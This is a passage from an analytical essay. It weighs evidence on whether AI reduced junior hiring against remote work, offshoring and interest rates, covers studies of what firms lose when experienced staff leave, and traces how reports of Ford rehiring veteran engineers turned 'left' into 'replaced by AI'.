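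Controlling for each firm in each month makes the estimated decline later and smaller. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) reports that the decline then becomes significant only in 2024, and acknowledges that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 fits AI better than one in 2022, because employers had better AI tools by then. But the size of the estimate is sensitive to the data and to which firms are included. The first version of the study, from August 2025, put the within-firm shortfall in the most exposed group at about 11%. With improved data, the same method gives about 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Looser rules about which firms to include give about 7%, which is statistically distinguishable from zero.

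The ADP sample also has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a government household survey. The two sources roughly agree for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. In goods-producing industries, which include carmaking, the most exposed young workers in the survey did slightly better than the least exposed, though the difference could be chance. Findings from software and finance therefore shouldn't be applied to carmakers without further evidence.

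### Remote work and the missing offshoring control

Researchers have studied offshoring less closely than interest rates, but remote work is a close proxy, since companies could often send abroad the jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that studies of AI exposure may be picking up the effects of remote work. Across occupations, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

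The data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When AI and remote work are tested separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either one predicts that the junior share of new hires will fall by about 5 percentage points by 2025. When the regression includes both, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

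Lambert and Schindler's explanation is that remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and slower to learn. In their model, a junior adds some output but takes up some of a senior colleague's time. Suppose a junior produces 60% as much as a senior and uses 20% of a senior's time, for a net contribution of 40% of a senior's output. If remote work raises the time spent on supervision to 30%, the net contribution falls by a quarter, to 30%, and the firm has less reason to hire juniors.

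Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran almost the same regression on ADP data and got the opposite result. With AI exposure and remote work both included, the AI effect on the junior share of hires grew from −0.64 percentage points per standard deviation in 2022 to −1.52 in 2025, and remote work had no negative effect. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since Lambert and Schindler use CVs and a seniority classification from Revelio Labs, while the ADP study measures juniors by age. When two measures overlap this much, small errors in either can determine which one appears to have the effect, as in the example with the faulty offshorability measure. Lambert and Schindler simulated such errors and concluded that only an implausibly poor AI measure could have produced their result by mistake.

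Even if remote work predicts hiring better than AI exposure does, it may be standing in for offshoring, since both would reduce American hiring in jobs that people can do on a laptop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to rule out outsourcing by looking at exposed occupations that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller, receptionist and office clerk, where young workers' employment also grew more slowly. This helps rule out outsourcing in those occupations, but not in engineering, because engineers do much of their work on computers. Nobody seems to have tested AI exposure against a direct measure of offshoring in the same way.

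*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* offers some evidence from India, which receives offshored work, by comparing IT services firms whose work is more and less exposed to AI. Annual net hiring fell from 8.3% to 3.1% at the highly exposed firms but held near 7.7% at firms that do engineering research and development. If American programming jobs had been moving to the highly exposed firms in large numbers, their hiring should have held up, unless AI was also reducing the labour they needed. The study covers only contractors, not multinationals' own Indian offices. Because hiring held steady at the engineering firms, offshoring remains a serious rival explanation for job losses among mechanical engineers.

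### Firms and workplaces that adopted AI

A job's exposure score is the same at every firm, whether or not the firm uses AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger instead identify firms that have adopted generative AI. Their data, also from Revelio Labs, combine the LinkedIn CVs of about 65 million American workers with nearly 200 million job adverts. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms (3.7%) had done so, and these firms had 16% of the jobs.

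In the May 2026 version of their paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, by about 9% relative to other firms after six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. To account for other problems at the firms, they also used a triple difference, which compares the gap between junior and senior employment growth at each adopter with the same gap at other firms. This removes the effect of a bad quarter that hits juniors and seniors equally. The result was again about 9%.

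Hosseini and Lichtinger also checked which tasks appeared in job adverts. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' adverts for junior jobs, with no similar change for senior jobs. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because it connects the hiring decline to particular work. But sending those tasks abroad would also remove them from American adverts. Hosseini and Lichtinger mention that others have proposed offshoring as an explanation. Their controls for each industry and level of seniority would remove its effect only if adopters and other firms in an industry offshored junior work at the same rate.

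The main objection is that adopters differed from other firms to begin with, since they are larger and may have reacted differently to the events of 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger reply that the two groups had followed similar trends for years, and that juniors at adopters did not respond differently to surprise changes in monetary policy. A second difficulty is that the decline began in early 2023, when the leading coding assistant could only suggest code as a developer typed. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers held back hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, but say their data can't test this directly. If they are right, AI reduced hiring before it was doing the work, and the jobs may come back if managers expected too much of it.

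Research in Denmark has found no such effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked workers about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official employment records. The first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, including for heavy users, early adopters and early-career jobs. Their *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) reports that most employers in exposed occupations have since introduced chatbots, and still finds no effect on workers or workplaces. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that AI adoption is not the main reason for the decline in early-career employment in Denmark.

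Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that comparing adopters with non-adopters can mislead for several reasons. If firms without AI also stop hiring juniors because they expect to adopt it soon, junior hiring falls in both groups and the comparison shows no difference. Workers also don't always report their AI use accurately. The Danish researchers' best answer is that they found no effect even among the heaviest users and at the workplaces that invested most, where a real but badly measured effect should still be visible. But their first results run only to late 2024, before companies had agents that could finish a task alone.

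The meaning of a null result also depends on how much people used the tools. Suppose workers used AI for 4% of their hours, and each hour of use removed the need for half an hour of labour. Employment would fall by 2%, the smallest fall the first Danish study could detect, even though AI was displacing a lot of labour wherever people used it. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) does this kind of calculation for several American data sets. As use rises, the same rate of displacement should become easier to detect.

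Danish employers may also behave differently from American ones, though evidence from neighbouring countries is mixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe a Swedish study by Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues that compared occupations within the same employer. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT's release. The Swedish researchers used exposure scores and the Danish researchers used reported adoption, so method may explain as much of the disagreement as geography.

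### The whole labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studies whether AI has changed the kinds of jobs Americans do. It tracks the occupational mix with a dissimilarity index, the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix of a starting month. If 2% of workers moved from clerical to nursing jobs, for example, the index would be 2. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, published by Brookings, reports that the shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs stayed steady over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that the occupational mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before companies were widely using AI. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the lab still saw stability and called anxiety about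 AI's effect on the labour market "largely speculative".

The index is too coarse to detect the pattern in the ADP data. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point difference in growth for those exposed young workers equals at most 1.2% of all jobs, spread over three and a half years. The Budget Lab's researchers do not claim to rule out such effects. Their conclusion is about disruption across the economy, and they say that judging AI's true impact will require better data on its use.

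The ADP researchers agree with them on that wider question. Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

### Software developers

Any effect of AI on employment should appear first among programmers. Crane and Soto's *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) reports that employment in programming-intensive occupations has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but much more slowly than before. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the slowdown in that study at roughly 3 percentage points.

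Crane and Soto then tested whether programmers simply worked in industries that were slowing down. They estimated how fast programming jobs would have grown if they had kept pace with the industries that employ programmers. If 60% of programmers work in an industry growing by 1% and 40% in one growing by 3%, the expected growth is 1.8%, and any shortfall must come from something particular to programming. They found a shortfall that began around the time of ChatGPT's release. AI would explain it, but so would the Section 174 tax change or a move to hire programmers abroad, because both affect programmers more than their colleagues in other jobs.

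Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, points out that developer employment was at a record level after three years of AI use. That disproves the prediction of a collapse, but employment might have grown faster without AI. Trends also differed by age, with ADP's records showing about 20% fewer developers aged 22 to 25 in September 2025 than in late 2022.

Recent job adverts look better for exposed occupations. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) shows the gap in adverts between the most and least exposed occupations narrowing from 40% in July 2026 to 29% in September. In software, jobs with AI in their title account for 37% of the increase in adverts between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Companies can advertise these jobs and still hire few beginners.

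In 2025, economists argued largely over whether young workers in exposed jobs were falling behind at all, because the main monthly household survey showed little sign of it. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) now finds an effect in that survey's later data compatible in size with the ADP figure, although the definitions and dates differ. More of the debate is now about the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, describes a Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker that found less early-career hiring in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. After adjustment, some of that decline may have started earlier. The lab also cites research by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis in which exposure was associated with rising employment across whole sectors through 2024.

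### Why slower hiring is visible and a single layoff is not

Most of these studies find the change in hiring rather than layoffs. In the ADP data, young workers became less likely to leave their firms, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. AI-driven layoffs would have made it smaller in the highly exposed occupations. Fewer juniors also left the AI-adopting firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, but hiring fell by more than departures did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one partial exception, a study of unemployment claims in California with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

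Researchers can detect a small reduction in hiring by combining data from thousands of firms. Suppose 1,000 firms each hire an average of 10 juniors a year, and AI lowers the average to 9. One firm's total varies by about three from year to year through chance alone, so a drop from 10 to 9 at that firm doesn't show that AI had an effect. Across all 1,000 firms, hiring falls from about 10,000 to 9,000, while chance changes the total by only about 100 if the firms' hiring varies independently. A recession would affect all the firms together, so researchers still need a comparison group.

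The average doesn't show which firms changed. Among 1,000 firms that each hire the same number of juniors, junior hiring falls by 10% if every firm cuts it by 10%, or if 100 firms stop hiring juniors and the other 900 carry on as before. So an estimate that AI lowered junior employment by 9% at adopters doesn't show whether a particular graduate missed out on a job because of AI, and it can't be subtracted from a particular company's layoffs. If a firm cuts 20% of its exposed staff, AI could have caused none of the cuts or all of them.

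The regression also can't show whether AI caused a particular firm's layoff. If a carmaker dismisses 10% of every department, the cut goes into β, the term for that firm in that month. If it dismisses 300 design engineers and nobody else, the cut affects γ whether the cause was AI, the cancellation of the vehicle they were designing or the transfer of their work to Brazil. Across thousands of firms, some of the other causes average out or are captured by the controls, but an analyst studying one firm has to find out what happened to the work.

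The results give little support to claims that AI is replacing experienced engineers in general. In the ADP study, employment growth for workers aged 50 and over differed by about 1 percentage point between the most and least exposed occupations, well within the range of chance. A single company could still be an exception, but showing that would require evidence from its own records.

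## What is lost when experienced engineers leave

Even if AI isn't replacing experienced engineers in general, individual firms still lose them through layoffs, buyouts and retirement. When a firm's products later have problems, or it asks some of those engineers to come back, commentators often treat this as proof of why they left. Whether it is evidence of the cause depends on what experienced engineers take with them when they leave.

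### Knowledge outside the files

Institutional knowledge is what a firm's staff know about its products and past failures, much of which they have never written down. It includes judgement that is hard to put into words. An engineer who has approved brake parts for twenty years may see from a drawing that the supplier won't be able to make one dimension accurately enough, without being able to state a rule for it. Staff also remember failures that drawings seldom record. A bracket may be four millimetres thick because a three-millimetre version cracked in a winter test years ago, and a newcomer who doesn't know this may thin it again to save weight.

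Experienced engineers also know whom to ask. *Individual Experience and Experience Working Together*, a study in the journal Management Science, treats knowing who knows what as a predictor of how fast people learn. When a veteran leaves, her colleagues lose her contacts as well as her knowledge.

Documents can hold dimensions, test results, procedures and, if someone takes the trouble, the reasons for a decision. The firm could have filed a note about the cracked bracket. Judgement is harder to record, because the engineer can't list in advance every case in which she would object, and she can't write down something she hasn't noticed.

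One example is Fogbank, a secret material used in the US Navy's W76 nuclear warhead. In 2000 the US government decided to start making Fogbank again, after closing the plant that had produced it. Most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available, according to a 2009 article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Staff had to reconstruct the process from historical records.

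The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008, and that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, spent $69 million on Fogbank production problems. The auditors blamed sparse records and the departure of almost all the experts. The NNSA denied having lost the knowledge. But in the same set of answers, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it acknowledged that it had lost many experienced people to retirement and that this made the job harder.

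According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, modern cleaning methods were removing an impurity that Fogbank needed, and the original makers had never known that it mattered. The site is a weak source, but the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico also singles out the impurity in *Curating the Stockpile*, its post about the Los Alamos article. If the makers didn't know the impurity mattered, even interviewing every retired technician would not have solved the problem.

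### A model of organisational forgetting

Economists can't observe a firm's knowledge directly, so they infer it from the hours the firm needs to make something. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft took less labour to build as a manufacturer built more of them. Engineers came to expect a fall of 20% each time total past output doubled. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, combines this learning curve with a formula for forgetting from Argote, Beckman and Epple's *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). In simplified form:

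a = c × E^θ

E(this month) = δ × E(last month) + q(last month)

Here a is labour per unit of work, as in the headcount decomposition, and c is a constant. E is the firm's stock of experience, and q is the number of units it makes in a month. δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next, so a firm with δ equal to 1 loses no experience. The exponent θ is negative, and each doubling of experience reduces labour per unit by the fraction 1 − 2^θ, called the learning rate.

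With a learning rate of 20%, 2^θ is 0.8, so θ is about −0.322. If the firm loses 40% of its experience, labour hours per unit rise by a factor of 0.6^−0.322, or about 18%. The table repeats the calculation for other losses and for a steeper learning rate of 35%, the lower end of what Benkard found for one airliner.

| Experience lost | Rise in hours per unit at a 20% learning rate | Rise in hours per unit at a 35% learning rate |
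|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 15% |
| 40% | 18% | 37% |
| 60% | 34% | 77% |

A firm can lose a much larger share of its experience than of its staff. Suppose a department has 25 veterans with 24 years' service each and 75 other engineers with four years each, or 900 years in all. If 15 veterans take a buyout, the department loses 15% of its staff but 360 years of service, 40% of the total. If the remaining 85 engineers then each need 18% more time per job, output falls by 28%, almost twice the fall in headcount. Years of service are a crude measure of experience, since some people learn little after their fifth year and others train many of their colleagues, but the loss still depends on who leaves as well as how many.

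The firm then rebuilds its experience slowly. If δ is 0.96, as Benkard estimates, a firm in a steady state that suffers a one-off loss of experience but keeps producing at its old rate needs about 34 months to make up three-quarters of the loss.

Forgetting can also hide the effect of AI. An AI tool that saves 15% of the labour per unit multiplies that labour by 0.85, while losing 40% of the experience multiplies it by 1.18. Together they leave labour per unit almost unchanged, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the tool was useless or that the veterans had contributed nothing.

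### Shipyards that may not have forgotten

Argote and colleagues tested whether American shipyards that built cargo ships during the Second World War lost knowledge over time. If yards kept everything they learned, building a ship two years ago should help productivity today as much as building one last month. They found that knowledge from production depreciated rapidly, so a yard's total past output greatly overstated the knowledge it still had.

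Another economist, Peter Thompson, went back to the records of Calship, one of the largest yards building the standard cargo vessels known as Liberty ships, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997). Output per worker there rose impressively, but the rise was strongly associated with more equipment per worker and with lower quality, which he measured by a ship's probability of developing fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. Some of the apparent learning therefore came from extra machinery and from building worse ships.

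Ten years later, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used data from the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships each yard was building. He found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". So the shipyards, the best-known case of organisational forgetting, are poor evidence that firms lose knowledge quickly.

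### Lockheed's L-1011

Better evidence comes from the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Benkard obtained the company's record of direct labour hours for each of the 250 aircraft. Production ranged from four to 42 aircraft a year, which helps to separate learning from forgetting. At a steady rate of production, a firm that learns fast and forgets a little looks much like one that learns more slowly and forgets nothing.

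The hours Lockheed needed to build each aircraft fell, as the learning curve predicts, until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose, although Lockheed was still gaining experience of building the plane. A strike at the end of 1977 can't explain the rise, because hours reached another peak with the 181st aircraft, in March 1980. Output was high at that point, so the peak wasn't caused by Lockheed keeping idle workers on the payroll during a slump.

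Benkard found that letting experience decay over time cut the unexplained variation in the standard learning-curve model by more than three-quarters. His preferred estimate is that the firm kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% after a year. At the learning rates he found, a year without production would raise labor hours per aircraft by roughly 36% to 43%.

The 61% figure doesn't measure what a firm loses when people leave, because Benkard inferred forgetting from output and hours. Without staff records, he could not separate the departure of skilled workers from the fading skills of those who stayed. Lockheed's union contract also magnified any change in staffing, because the company had to fill each opening from its existing staff where it could, then fill the vacancy this created, and so on. One opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

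According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?*, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists who had worked at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, asked whether workers really forget when an assembly line slows down or whether other disruptions raise costs. The L-1011 evidence also comes from people repeating assembly tasks. An engineer who designs one gearbox every four years learns differently, so the percentages could be larger or smaller for her.

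Lockheed also lost experience when it introduced a version of its airliner with a shorter fuselage, because only about 70% of the experience from one version carried over to the other. At a 20% learning rate, starting a new product with 70% of the old experience raises hours per unit by 12%, even if nobody has left. A carmaker switching from petrol engines to batteries should expect a bigger setback, since petrol engines and batteries have less in common than two versions of the same airliner.

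### When an employee dies unexpectedly

Comparing firms that lost people with firms that didn't can mislead, because people leave troubled firms. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) avoided this problem in *How Substitutable Are Workers?* by studying deaths. They used German social security records to find about 34,000 small firms where a worker had died unexpectedly. They excluded deaths of workers who had been in hospital or off sick for a long time in the previous five years. They compared these firms with similar ones where nobody had died, and the two groups had followed the same trends before the deaths.

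In the year after an employee died, the other employees' pay rose by about 0.6%. It should not have changed if firms could easily replace the person. The extra pay for all the remaining staff totalled about €4,241 over five years, or 13% of the average deceased worker's annual earnings. The increases went mainly to colleagues in the same occupation, whom the firm now had more reason to keep, and were larger where few people in the area did that kind of work. When a manager or specialist died, colleagues in other occupations earned less afterwards, which suggests that their work had depended on that person.

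Jäger and colleagues used a model of hiring and pay to estimate from these changes that replacing a worker costs 65% to 278% of the person's annual salary. Surveys of firms' spending on recruitment and training usually find about one month's pay, which suggests that much of the cost of losing someone falls outside those budgets. For an engineer on $120,000 a year, the study's range is $78,000 to $334,000 and the survey figure is $10,000.

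The study has no data on revenue, productivity or quality, so its cost estimate depends on the model. The firms had fewer than 30 employees, and a large carmaker can more easily move someone from another team. A layoff also differs from a death, because the employer chooses who goes and may no longer need the work. A firm that has cancelled a truck, for example, doesn't have to replace the truck's engineers. The replacement cost matters when the work continues, as a firm implies it will when it says that AI has taken over a job.

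### Product quality after people leave

The closest thing to a direct measurement of quality comes from smartphones made in China. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2022) traced nearly 50 million phones to the assembly line and week that produced them, then tracked repairs and replacements over four years of use. Each additional percentage point in a line's weekly resignation rate was associated with 0.74% to 0.79% more failures. If a line's rate rose from 5% to 10%, its phones would fail about 4% more often.

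Workers tended to quit just after payday. Phones made in those weeks failed 10.2% more often than phones made just before payday, when the fewest people left. The payday timing makes the study more convincing because it is unrelated to how hard a particular phone is to build, although it might affect how carefully the remaining staff work. The manufacturer's stringent tests missed the extra faults. Moon told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Why Employee Turnover Costs More Than You Think*, that even simplified factory work needs people who are used to working together. However, the study covers assembly workers who resigned, so it gives little indication of how many faults to expect after a carmaker dismisses engineers.

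In January 2024, a Boeing 737 flying over Oregon lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit. The accident shows how experience and documents can fail together. The NTSB, the US air accident investigator, found in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) that Boeing's factory had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that hold the plug in place. Someone had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and the bolts were not put back when it was closed.

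Boeing had cut production and staff after two fatal crashes grounded the 737 MAX, and the pandemic led to further cuts. When it raised output again in 2022, it hired people who had never worked in manufacturing. The door team's most experienced member, who normally opened the plugs, was on leave on the day in question. Neither the manager nor the four other team members on duty had ever opened one. New staff learned by watching experienced colleagues, but they had little chance to see a plug opened. Boeing's records show that staff had opened or removed the plugs on only six aircraft between 2022 and September 2023, at a factory that was building at least 30 aircraft a month.

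Boeing had a written instruction requiring anyone who opened the plug to create a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection once the plug was closed. But the instruction was more than 50 pages long and covered exceptions at greater length than when to create a record. It had also caused compliance problems for at least ten years, including years when the workforce was more experienced, so the loss of veterans can't be the whole explanation. The NTSB gave inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause, and noted that fairly inexperienced staff can meet quality standards if they get all three.

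Research on layoffs covers output and sales more than faults. Okudaira, Takizawa and Yamanouchi (2022), in *Does Employee Downsizing Work?*, followed Japanese factories whose parent companies announced large job cuts through buyouts between 2008 and 2012, when such cuts were nearly always a sign of trouble. Compared with similar factories, employment fell by about 10% and had not recovered four years later, production fell by 20%, and investment in equipment fell even more. The factories did not become more productive or introduce more new products than the others.

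Firms often aim buyouts at older staff, but in these factories the share of workers in their twenties fell most. The researchers suggest that young people saw the announcement as a sign that they had less of a future at the firm. Even a firm that keeps its experienced staff can therefore lose the people they would have taught.

Car buyers may react to layoffs before any fault appears. The American Marketing Association's *The Commercial Consequences of Collective Layoffs* (2020) describes a study of 205 mass layoffs by carmakers in nine countries. According to IESE Business School, the company's sales in the country of the layoffs fell after two out of three announcements. Companies often announce layoffs because sales are already weak, so the two-thirds figure by itself doesn't show that the layoffs put buyers off. Sales also don't measure the quality of the cars.

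### Using AI to keep what veterans know

Some firms hope to store their veterans' knowledge in AI systems, as Ford does with its technicians' successful repairs. This can work well for knowledge that leaves a written or digital record. AI can search decades of test reports for mentions of a cracked bracket, or use a 50-page instruction to answer a worker's question, if the worker thinks to ask.

An AI system can't retrieve a reason that nobody recorded. With access to every surviving Fogbank file, it might have suggested the impurity, but the engineers would still have had to test it. What a system learns from veterans also becomes less useful when the firm changes a supplier or a battery design, and the firm then needs somebody who can tell which parts still apply.

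Cuts to junior hiring create a slower problem. If a department that usually hires five graduates a year hires none for three years, a decade later it will be short of up to 15 engineers with ten years' experience. It can recruit from rivals, but those engineers won't know the history of its products. The studies that found falling junior employment at firms using AI are too recent to show such a shortage. In software, the decline in human code review could make the shortage worse, because review comments were one of the few places where experienced engineers wrote down their judgement.

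### What falling quality and rehiring show about the cause

If quality falls after experienced engineers leave, the firm probably needed what they knew. The decline is little evidence of why they left, because layoffs driven by AI, offshoring, cost-cutting or the EV transition can all lower quality and lead a firm to ask people back.

| Why the engineers left | How quality could suffer | Why the firm might rehire |
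|---|---|---|
| Offshoring | The new team doesn't know the design's history | To correct the work or bring it home |
| Buyouts to cut costs | The people with the most experience took the money | The remaining staff can't cover the work |
| EV transition | Staff start again on unfamiliar products | Demand for the old products returns |
| AI replacement | The system misses faults that a veteran would have caught | To check or correct the system's work |

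Rehiring alone does not show whether AI was involved in the original job cuts, which takes other evidence to establish. Klarna brought back people it had replaced with AI, Ultium Cells recalled workers it had sent home while demand for electric vehicles was weak, and Stellantis needed its European engineers to fix a platform that an Indian contractor had developed. All three firms turned out to need people they had tried to do without. The same caution applies to Ford's decision to rehire veteran engineers.

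The work that returning engineers do is better evidence of whether AI replaced them than the fact that they return. If they spend their time correcting an AI system's output on tasks they used to do themselves, the firm had probably handed those tasks to the system. If they train a system that the firm bought after they left, that system can't have replaced them, although managers may have been expecting something like it. A firm may also rehire because its budget has recovered.

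Faults are more useful evidence if an analyst can trace them to a particular team and date, as Moon and colleagues did with phones. A truck that goes on sale in 2026 may contain parts designed in 2022, so a recall that year could result from work done before a 2023 layoff. Complaints in the first months after a layoff are mostly about products that the old team designed. Analysts can then compare parts from before and after the departures, in groups that lost many veterans and groups that lost few. If the faults cluster in parts that an AI system designed or inspected, AI is more likely to be part of the explanation. If they cluster wherever veterans left, whether or not the group used AI, the loss of experience is enough to explain them.

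Even then, the faults are evidence against a claim of full replacement, because they suggest that the system did not match the engineers' output. They do not show whether managers cut the jobs believing that the system could do the work.

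## Ford's veteran engineers: the tests applied to one company

In June 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that Ford had replaced its experienced engineers with AI and then had to hire them back, a broader claim than Ford's executives had made. Ford has cut staff repeatedly since 2019 and has published a good deal about its AI tools and quality problems, so an outsider can check much of the story.

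### What the executives said

On June 25, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a yearly study of new-car quality by the market research firm JD Power. Two executives had explained the result to reporters on a call the day before. Most later coverage is based on Bloomberg's report of that call, which Transport Topics republished as *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Over the previous three years, Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers, known inside the company as "gray beards". Many were former employees, and others came from suppliers.

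Charles Poon, vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had "mistakenly" thought it would get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and feeding it the company's design requirements. He said Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. According to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*, many of them left before Ford could use what they knew to improve the AI tools. Moore (2026) reports in the trade magazine Assembly (*Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*) that Poon said these engineers had retired or left.

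Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, said the company had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. The specialists now run mandatory meetings to look for weaknesses in a part before it reaches a factory, and they have reprogrammed some of the AI tools.

Poon and Galhotra admitted that Ford had expected too much of AI and had lost expertise it needed, but neither said that Ford had dismissed anyone because of AI.

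### How "left" became "replaced"

Many retellings supplied the missing cause of the departures. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* says that Ford let its experienced engineers go. Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* presents the departures as replacement by AI in its headline, and the article counts Ford among companies that rehired laid-off staff but doesn't say when Ford laid them off. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, attributes the replacement story to Bloomberg, and the summary of his article shown in search results says that Ford "fired many of its engineers in favor of using AI". Fox 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* refers to "AI-related layoffs" without giving a date, number or source, though its headline uses the more cautious "reported layoffs".

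Later accounts also changed the cause of Ford's costs. Bloomberg had written that quality troubles cost Ford billions. Bradley attributes the billions to replacing inspectors with AI, and The Independent, in a passage quoted in Angry Bear's *At Ford, AI wasn't ready for prime time*, blames "automation issues". Accounts also differ on a $1 billion figure. Transport Topics' copy of the report says Ford expects $1 billion in warranty and materials costs this year, while Ground News' *Ford Rehires Engineers After A.I. Backfires* says Ford expects to reduce its costs by that amount. The second version is more believable, because recalls alone were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg's *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (2026).

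The OECD's incident monitor, whose software had already attributed all of Detroit's lost office jobs to AI, also produced an entry on this story. The entry, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls*, states that Ford "replaced experienced engineers with AI-driven quality control and diagnostic systems" and that this resulted in safety incidents and 94 recalls.

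The software classified each of the entry's 11 articles separately, seven as reports of an AI incident and four as background information in which AI had caused no harm. Two of the 11 are the same Bloomberg story on different Bloomberg sites, and the software put one in each class. The safety incidents seem to come from an article on the site Gadget Review, which mixed the engineers' story with fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system.

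The car site Motor1 changed its article and headline on July 2 after Ford sent it a statement, according to a note at the top of Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Ford said in the statement that it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Fortune also updated its article with comments from a Ford spokesperson, who used an almost identical sentence but said the company had "hired" the specialists. Despite its headline, The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) describes them as rehired, newly hired or promoted.

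Of the 350 veteran engineers, only the former employees can be people Ford lost and took back, because those it promoted had never left and those from suppliers may never have worked there. Ford hasn't published how many were former employees. Ford (2026) reports hiring roughly 300 veterans in vehicle engineering, so some of the 350 may work elsewhere in the company. Even if all 350 had been former employees, they would equal about 7% of the 5,300 US salaried jobs that Ford has lost since 2020.

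### The cuts and the cameras, in order

| Date | Jobs | AI in inspection |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Ford cuts 7,000 white-collar jobs worldwide | |
| September 2020 | Early-retirement offers, meant to remove 1,400 US salaried jobs | |
| August 2022 | Ford cuts 2,000 salaried and 1,000 contract jobs | |
| May 2023 | One truck plant has added 300 human inspectors | |
| June 2023 | Ford lays off engineers in the United States and Canada | |
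| From about mid-2023 | Ford starts adding the veteran specialists | |
| Spring 2024 | Ford cuts the F-150 Lightning plant's workforce by two-thirds | Phone cameras check parts at the Van Dyke plant |
| December 2024 | | AiTriz, a live-video system, goes into use |
| October 2025 | | Ford reports 900 AI cameras |
| June 2026 | Ford reports more than 350 specialists | Ford reports more than 1,000 cameras |

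The 2019 round removed about a tenth of Ford's salaried staff, according to Fox Business' *Ford cutting 7,000 white-collar jobs, about 10% of its global salaried workforce*. Galhotra, then president for the Americas, told employees about the 2020 offers, according to Michigan Public's *Ford cutting 1,400 US salaried jobs with retirement offers* (2020). Early-retirement offers go to people late in their careers, so the 2020 round was the most likely of the rounds to remove the kind of engineer Ford later wanted back. Lem Yeung, the engine engineer, got his buyout offer in 2021.

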